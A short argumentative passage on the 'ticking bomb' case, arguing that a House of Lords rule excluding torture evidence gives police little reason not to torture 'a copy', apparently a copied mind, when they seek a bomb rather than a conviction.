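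Rules against using torture evidence in court matter much less when a bomb is about to explode. The House of Lords excluded such evidence, but some of its judges accepted that the government could still act on information obtained by torture to save lives. Police who torture a copy want to find the bomb more than they want a conviction. They can search the building and defuse the bomb without mentioning the copy to a judge, so a rule about evidence gives them little reason not to torture it.
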